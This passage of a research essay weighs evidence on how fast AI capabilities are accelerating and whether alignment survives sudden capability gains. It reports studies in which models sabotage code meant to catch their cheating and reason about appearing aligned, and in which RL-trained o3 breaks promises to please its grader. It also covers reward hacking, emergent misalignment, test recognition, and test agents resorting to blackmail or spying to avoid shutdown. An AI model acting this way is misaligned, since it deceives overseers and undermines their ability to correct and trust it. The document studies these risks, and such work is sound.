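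Pope answered in a comment that such a world is close to impossible, and expressed the disagreement in terms of probability. Let *G* be the claim that learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps. Bayes' rule gives

odds of *G* after seeing the human leap = odds of *G* before × P(leap if *G* is true) / P(leap if *G* is false)

Both sides can agree that a human leap was almost certain if *G* is true. On Pope's reading, Soares thinks that it would have been very unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because wasted learning explains it completely. For someone who starts with a 20% belief in *G*, the effect is:

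| Probability of the human leap if *G* is false | Belief in *G* afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Mowshowitz's argument correctly shows that the last row is too extreme, but it doesn't show that the first is right. To justify 100%, Pope would have to know what caused the leap, and researchers on human evolution still disagree about that. The middle row seems the most reasonable. It treats the human case as weak evidence for a general tendency, and a few good measurements of AI systems could easily outweigh that evidence.

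Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff resemble culture more than Pope admits. He compares AI doing AI research to people working out better ways to teach, and AI seeking training data to adults preparing lessons for their children. Pope sees little similarity in the first case and a moderate amount in the second. Pope adds that resemblance is a poor way to estimate risk, and that one should model how each process works. He is right about this, because the returns to AI research and the supply of experimental compute can both be measured, and neither depends on how closely AI research resembles human teaching.

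### What one case can show

Human history proves that a general learning system can go far beyond the tasks that shaped it, and that its achievements can grow enormously while its hardware and basic design stay fixed. The last 50,000 years are evidence against the claim that large gains always need bigger machines or a new design.

Human evolution cannot show how common sudden gains are. Only a species that had made such a leap could study the question, so people would find one in their own past whether leaps are nearly inevitable or extraordinarily rare.

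The case is even less useful for predicting how long a leap would take in AI, because the answer depends on how one converts evolutionary time into training time, and the fossil record gives no reason to prefer one conversion over another. Suppose the human leap took the last 100,000 years and a training run takes 100 days. If the run corresponds to the four billion years of life on Earth, the leap takes under four minutes. If it corresponds to the seven million years of the human line, the leap takes about a day and a half. If one human generation corresponds to one generation of AI models, each taking six months to develop, the leap takes 2,500 years.

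## What do the measurements up to December 2026 show?

Researchers can measure AI progress directly, and in late 2026 two leading laboratories disclosed previously private figures. Most measures show progress speeding up since 2024, though the starting date differs between measures. The cause of the speedup is harder to establish.

### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Pretraining loss is the average loss per token over text that the model did not train on. Perplexity is *e* to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely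 tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 (2.5) for GPT-4. It was about 0.76 (2.1) for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems in 2026.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown. With the exponent of −0.05 that OpenAI found in 2020, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, so the drops get smaller as the loss falls.

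Part of the contrast comes from an unusually slow earlier period. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. From GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, more than twice the earlier slope but well under half the recent one. Loss also fell steeply near the start, by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released only four months apart.

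Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts that it is. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have introduced an error. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict. That would hide some real progress in 2024 and make the earlier slope too shallow, but it would not produce the fall in 2026.

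A more serious alternative is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime, which would be a hardware overhang inside one company.

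A rough calculation supports gw. If loss follows the 2020 scaling law, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times more effective compute. The largest data centres have grown about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it rose eightfold in those two years. Together, these gains would have increased effective compute about 90-fold, more than the fall required. But the 2020 law came from ordinary text, and it doesn't account for some of the code being inherently unpredictable, so the real requirement could be quite different.

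Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better methods. The evidence favours a combination of hardware and human discoveries over recursive self-improvement as the main cause so far.

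The two explanations predict different things for 2027, because a backlog of spare computing power and old ideas would run out. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's loss would fall to that range from 0.76 in about half a year at the recent rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. If the fast decline continued long after OpenAI had used up its backlog, AI's own contribution would become a much better explanation.

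### What loss leaves out

Loss measures only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

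| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Comparing these four models is close to testing new chips with the old method against old chips with a new method. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger model, and it scored 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. The new method therefore raised scores more than the larger model did, which favours researchers' discoveries as the source of fast gains. But the new method also relied on hardware, because reasoning models use more compute too.

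Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ calculations for training, and many used far less. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵, by the estimate behind Byrnes's comparison. Most of the new Claude models therefore needed less than five times the training compute of a model from early 2023, and they can do far more. This is strong evidence that ever larger training runs don't explain the gains in released models. It is weaker evidence about total compute, since the figure may leave out experiments and the training of larger models that served as teachers.

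### Task time horizons

A model's time horizon is METR's term for the measure Tadepalli used, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people need for each task. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is the time people need, and the model may finish much sooner.

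Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these values:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.5 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* describes the same change in METR's own estimates, where the doubling time fell from seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) to 3.5 months (about tenfold).

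The last value is very uncertain, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months at the low end of that interval and about two months at the high end. Even the slower rate is faster than the earlier pace, but measuring the trend after early 2026 well requires harder tasks.

Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that three began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more inference compute and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the data can't be used to separate the effects of these three changes. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, continued on a linear trend. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside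 tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

This evidence supports the explanation that researchers discovered something that made more compute useful. AI need not have improved itself, and the gain may have been temporary. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of a laboratory's training compute in two years, its compute grows 50-fold even if the total stays the same. After that, it can at most double again unless the total grows.

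The tasks are another weakness. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involve working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too close to its own circle. As an example of the difference from real work, METR's *Notes* report that about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in one popular benchmark would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined programming tasks, but weaker evidence about open-ended research.

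### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Researchers had earlier disagreed about sudden gains in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² calculations, and then improved abruptly. Wei and colleagues noted that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from smaller models.

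Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two kinds of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

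Later work did not fully support them. It showed that some thresholds are real and that researchers can sometimes predict them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave credit for small improvements. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training small models further on a particular task made the ability appear earlier. They could use this to predict when it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

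The mathematical results of 2026 resemble Wei's examples. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking solutions began to appear with the upgrade to the model at 0.76. A proof with one irreparable gap earns no credit, so a modest improvement in reliability can turn many failures into successes, though the jump was still real for mathematicians. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

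A metric can also hide progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew 45-fold while OpenAI's loss barely moved. The acceleration therefore appears in 2024 when measured by time horizons alone, but in February 2026 when measured by loss alone. Neither date identifies a cause, because a sudden change in a score is compatible with steady growth in hardware, steady research, or a general method that the system learned in training. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see what changed inside the model, as Nanda and colleagues did for clock arithmetic.

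### How much AI speeds up AI research

*When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

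Engineers also do work other than coding. If coding took half their time and became eight times faster while everything else took as long as before, they would get about 1.8 times as much done. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa instead used standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Staff give much higher numbers when asked. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. Such ratings are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its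 small sample and the framing of its questions.

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The result surprised some forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

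METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the simplest hardware-driven account. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress that Anthropic now makes each year.

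Hardware could still matter in another way, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its inference compute. Staff ratings suggest that people are 12 times as productive, but progress seems to have only doubled in pace. Either staff overestimate their productivity or something else, such as a shortage of experimental compute, limits what they achieve. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view changed several times as it received more data. The best internal model was so new that much of its effect may not have appeared yet.

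The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports METR's warning that the speedup may not extend to messy tasks, where success is hard to define.

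Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

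Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

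This is the strongest evidence so far that recursive self-improvement has begun to matter, but not that an intelligence explosion is underway, which would require the pace to keep rising. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the self-improvement loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

AI working alone looks less impressive in a small public experiment. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for compute and running costs. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

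METR estimated, very roughly, that people need 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4%. The agents were therefore cheaper for small improvements but fell behind on larger ones. This supports the view that human judgement still mattered in mid-2026, and it fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly assists people instead of working alone. However, the models tested are now out of date, and speedrun participants had already used many of the easy ideas.

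METR (2026) explains why published successes such as AlphaEvolve cannot settle the question. Developers tend to report what worked, and it is hard to compare an AI's contribution with the human effort around it. Capability trends avoid this reporting bias, but they show a research speedup only after a company has trained a better model.

### From a speedup to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

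A simplified calculation shows why such an estimate has so much influence. Suppose that AI able to replace the best researchers needs three more years of progress at the old pace:

| How the pace changes from now on | Starting at 1.4 times the old pace | Starting at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 26 months | 18 months |
| It doubles after each old year's worth of progress | 15 months | 10.5 months |

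The forecast depends about as much on how the speedup grows as on its current size, and METR measured only the current size. The three-year distance is also a guess. Someone who thinks that better research judgement requires a new method, as Byrnes does, would put the distance much higher, and faster work on well-specified tasks might not shorten it.

thezvi quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. It assumes that the remaining work becomes automatable as steadily as the earlier work did.

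Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google already contradict such curves. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's chart. Slow adoption probably doesn't explain this, since these companies build the models and use them heavily. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

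## Does alignment survive a sudden gain in capability?

METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities progress has roughly doubled in pace doesn't show whether a much more capable model would still pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would not, because they think capabilities generalize further than alignment, while Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope think alignment generalizes further.

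### Why capabilities might generalize further

In a 2022 essay quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky argues that evidence from the world corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training then adjusts both the belief and the way of thinking that produced it. There is roughly one right answer about how the world works, so very different systems should converge on it. But many goals fit the same training examples, and no experiment can show a system that it has the wrong goal.

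Suppose a shop trains an AI agent to keep customers happy and scores it by their ratings. An agent whose goal is happy customers and an agent whose goal is high ratings behave alike at first, but later both learn enough about computers to change the ratings directly. If the second agent tries this with a false belief about the database, it fails and learns from the failure. But if its belief is correct, the ratings go up, and nothing has gone wrong by its own standard.

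Soares adds that greater capability gives a system reasons to abandon some of what it learned in training. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with its goals. A weak system may never notice this conflict, but Soares expects a stronger one to notice it and drop the habit, much as someone who learns arithmetic stops making old mistakes.

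This is a good reason to distrust obedience that is only a habit. It is a weaker reason to distrust a system whose main goal is to do what its operators want, because that system has a reason to shut down when they ask. The lack of automatic correction also doesn't mean a good goal will decay. Developers can do some of the correcting themselves when they see bad results. The argument depends on whether training usually produces shallow habits or the intended goal.

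### Human goals and reproductive fitness

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of shallow alignment is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that increased inclusive genetic fitness, meaning they left more copies of themselves through a person's own children and those of relatives. Our ancestors had no such concept, but hunger and sexual desire led them to act in ways that raised their fitness. Their descendants became clever enough to understand fitness, but also invented condoms, which let people have sex without reproducing. Soares points out that clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs, but not to rewire themselves to enjoy a meal only as a means to reproduction.

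Kaj Sotala replies that fitness measures how strongly selection favoured a trait and was never a goal for people to pursue. Selection gave people drives that still work, since people still like sweet food and sex. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that evolution has done fairly well even by the standard of fitness. Humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. The population has also grown enormously, although birth rates in most countries are now too low to sustain it.

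Byrnes avoids the question of what evolution "wanted" by imagining a designer who created people 100,000 years ago. She gave them a taste for sugar because it led them to eat healthily in Africa at that time, and she tested her design there. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. She would certainly be surprised, whether or not she was disappointed. Byrnes also says that as technology improves, people find ways to satisfy their drives more directly, which resembles reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by a route its developers did not intend.

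The human case shows that a drive can serve its designer's purpose in one environment and fail in another, even one the creature built itself, but it is a poor guide to how often this will happen with AI. Evolution could not make people want fitness, because nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn about honesty and harm from human writing before developers try to give them values. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that motives based on concepts like these should hold up better in new environments than motives based on sensations, such as sweetness.

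### Why alignment might generalize further

Beren Millidge made the opposite case in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging outcomes is much easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Byrnes gives a similar example in his summary of this position, saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows he is against it. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

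Millidge also cites experience with reward models, which score another model's outputs as a substitute for human judgement. Developers often build one by adding a small network, sometimes a single layer, to a language model, and the result works well enough to guide training. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad and avoid it. Such caution sacrifices little in matters of value, but a system can't become capable by avoiding everything it is unsure of.

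These arguments make it likely that a very capable AI would understand human values. Soares already accepts this, and the systems in his OpenMind example gave good answers to moral dilemmas. The disagreement is about whether a system that understands human values will act on them. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how training would instil values in the parts of a system that act from habit rather than from planning.

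He also acknowledges that a reward model can fail when a stronger system searches for outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose one harmful plan in a thousand gets a mistakenly high score. A system that considers ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding an overrated one. A system that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and may choose it if it picks the plan with the highest score. The increase in search ability alone makes the reward model unreliable, even though neither the reward model nor the system's goal has changed. For alignment to keep up, the reward model has to improve too.

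### Supervised and autonomous systems

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two positions by asking how much an AI does without supervision. If people check each important step, they can give feedback on every new option as it appears, and Millidge's argument works well. If an AI generates, selects and accumulates ideas by itself, it creates its own distribution shift. It meets options that its training never covered, and it may come to describe the world with concepts that its developers never used.

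Optimists could reply that people will stay involved, as they mostly are now, but Byrnes expects developers to build systems that no longer need people. Optimists could also hope that an AI would use its inventiveness only on its task, such as designing a protein, and never to rethink its own motives. In a discussion with Holden Karnofsky, Soares argued that real invention requires a mind to examine its own thinking, which leads it to examine its goals too. Byrnes is undecided about this and wants to know more about how such an AI would work.

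Developers could also do better than the designer in the story, because they can inspect a model's internal workings and could try to make a concept such as human welfare the system's actual goal. But the goal would have to survive every later change in the system's understanding. If an AI whose goal is to keep people healthy discovers how to copy minds into computers, its original concept of health may not determine whether a copy counts as a healthy person.

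Byrnes adds that obedience may not be enough for a good future. He thinks the research on dangerous viruses that governments fund carries far more risk than benefit, and an obedient AI would help with it. An AI that tried to talk governments out of it would need values that go beyond the preferences of the people it serves, but Millidge's argument relies on those preferences.

His distinction also shows why speed matters. Reviewers who examine an agent's work once a week have a week of new ideas to judge if the agent works at human speed, but nearly a year's worth if it works 50 times faster. Weekly reviews would then provide much less supervision, even if the agent's values were the same.

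### Does misbehaviour spread from one task to others?

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tested whether training a model to behave badly at one task changes its behaviour on others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions about other subjects, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the retrained model suggested a bored user try expired medications, recommended theft as a way to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

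When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the misbehaviour did not spread. The code was just as insecure, so the model seems to have generalized from the apparent intention behind it. This shows that alignment can break down far outside the subject of the training, but the model did not become more capable. The experiment also tested mostly what the model said in conversation, not whether it would pursue a harmful goal over a long project.

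In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic source of misalignment. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks where those methods worked. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, every measure of misalignment rose sharply at the moment the model learned to cheat. Nobody had trained it to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned.

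Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but not in some tasks where it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread, much as the cybersecurity class did for Betley and colleagues. The study does not measure how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and taught the model how.

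In another Anthropic experiment, in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, it often cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

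This result is reassuring about ordinary conversations, which don't look like tests, but less so about an agent that runs a company or a research programme, because such work is full of targets and scores. The experiment also can't show whether a more capable model would keep the same boundary between graded tasks and everything else.

Good behaviour can spread too, which supports Millidge. OpenAI researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning that included a small share of conversations rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking in other fields. The new traits resisted later attempts to remove them with harmful prompts or training.

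Chloe Li and colleagues developed a training method that is directly relevant to Soares's shutdown example. They trained models on documents explaining the reasons for their intended values before showing them any examples of good behaviour. In the test scenarios, an agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had chances to prevent this through blackmail or spying. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another.

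Both results show alignment carrying over to situations outside the training examples, as Millidge would expect. But the models were about as capable after this training as before, so the experiments can't show whether alignment would survive a sudden gain. Li and colleagues also did not test whether their method still works under reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

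During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often decides which outputs to reward. A model could learn to do the task as its developers intend, or it could become a reward-seeker, a model that works out what the grader will reward and does that. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish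 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader wanted, sometimes acknowledging that this conflicted with what its developers wanted. It understood their wishes and did something else, so understanding human values is not enough to make a system act on them.

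Højmark and colleagues used pairs of documents because, in a simpler version of the test, models told about only one authority's preference assumed that other authorities shared it. To check the improved method, they trained models to please a known authority, and the method identified the right one. They also measured preferences in programming style where neither choice is wrong, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In a separate test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat.

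The results cover programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training. The invented documents may also have affected behaviour directly, since both sets made the early version keep its promises more often than before. The experiment always involved a grader, so it does not show what a reward-seeker would do without one, which is the more important question for a system that has escaped supervision. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the same method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference, but so could the kind of tasks the developers used.

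Training can favour reward-seeking even if nobody designs a reward for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

Here *z* is how strongly an output shows some trait, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that output, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. A trait therefore spreads if outputs that have it tend to earn more reward.

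Suppose a model starts by thinking about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training sets the frequency of each kind of attempt to its share of the previous round's successes, the model thinks about the grader in 14% of attempts after one round and about 86% after ten. This happens even though the reward depends only on success. The paper demonstrates the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, then tests the equation on small language models.

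Teun van der Weij and colleagues address the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simple mathematical model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

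An invented example shows why. Suppose each round of training on one kind of task multiplies the odds of a specialised habit by 1.5, while a round on any kind of task multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by only 1.1. After 100 rounds on a single kind of task, the specialised habit is far ahead. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly across 20 kinds of task, each specialised habit is reinforced in only five rounds, and its odds rise about eightfold. Thinking about the grader is reinforced in all 100, so its odds rise about 14,000-fold.

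Soares expects general skills to emerge because many different tasks reinforce them. By the same logic, varied training could reinforce a general motive to score well, which would make his claim about alignment more plausible. But honesty would spread too wherever it earned more reward, as it seems to have done in OpenAI's experiment. These models of training also describe only which traits become common, so they do not predict how a reward-seeker would behave once it was capable enough to take control of its own rewards.

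### More compute for the same design

If a developer trains a new model with more compute but a familiar design and training method, the distribution shift comes mainly from what the model can do and where people use it. People give it longer tasks and more access, and it finds weaknesses in its tests that earlier models missed. Evidence from the previous model is more useful here than when a gain has another cause, because the two models are designed and trained in similar ways.

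Anthropic's recent figures are encouraging. IT之家 reports that automated misalignment scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan warned that larger models are also better at recognizing tests, so some of the improvement may not be real. The o3 results also suggest that the effect of more compute on alignment depends on how a developer uses it. More pre-training may improve a model's understanding of human values, while more reinforcement learning on tasks with flawed graders may make it less likely to act on them.

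Tests retain some value even when models recognize them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. Surprisingly, models that thought a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. But OpenAI notes that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A large jump in capability could make many tests obsolete at once.

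Low rates of misbehaviour can also matter more as agents do more work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% on a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan. Over 20 independent chances to cheat, the probability of cheating at least once would be 15% at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and 57% at Claude Fable 5.2's.

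### A successor that AI designs

When AI systems design a new model, the distribution shift can be in the training method. A technique that made the old model honest may have depended on some feature that the new one lacks, such as reasoning written in readable text. Human developers can cause the same problem when they change a design. But when an AI system makes the change, the developers may understand less of it, and they also have to trust that system. The sabotage MacDiarmid and colleagues found shows how that trust could be misplaced.

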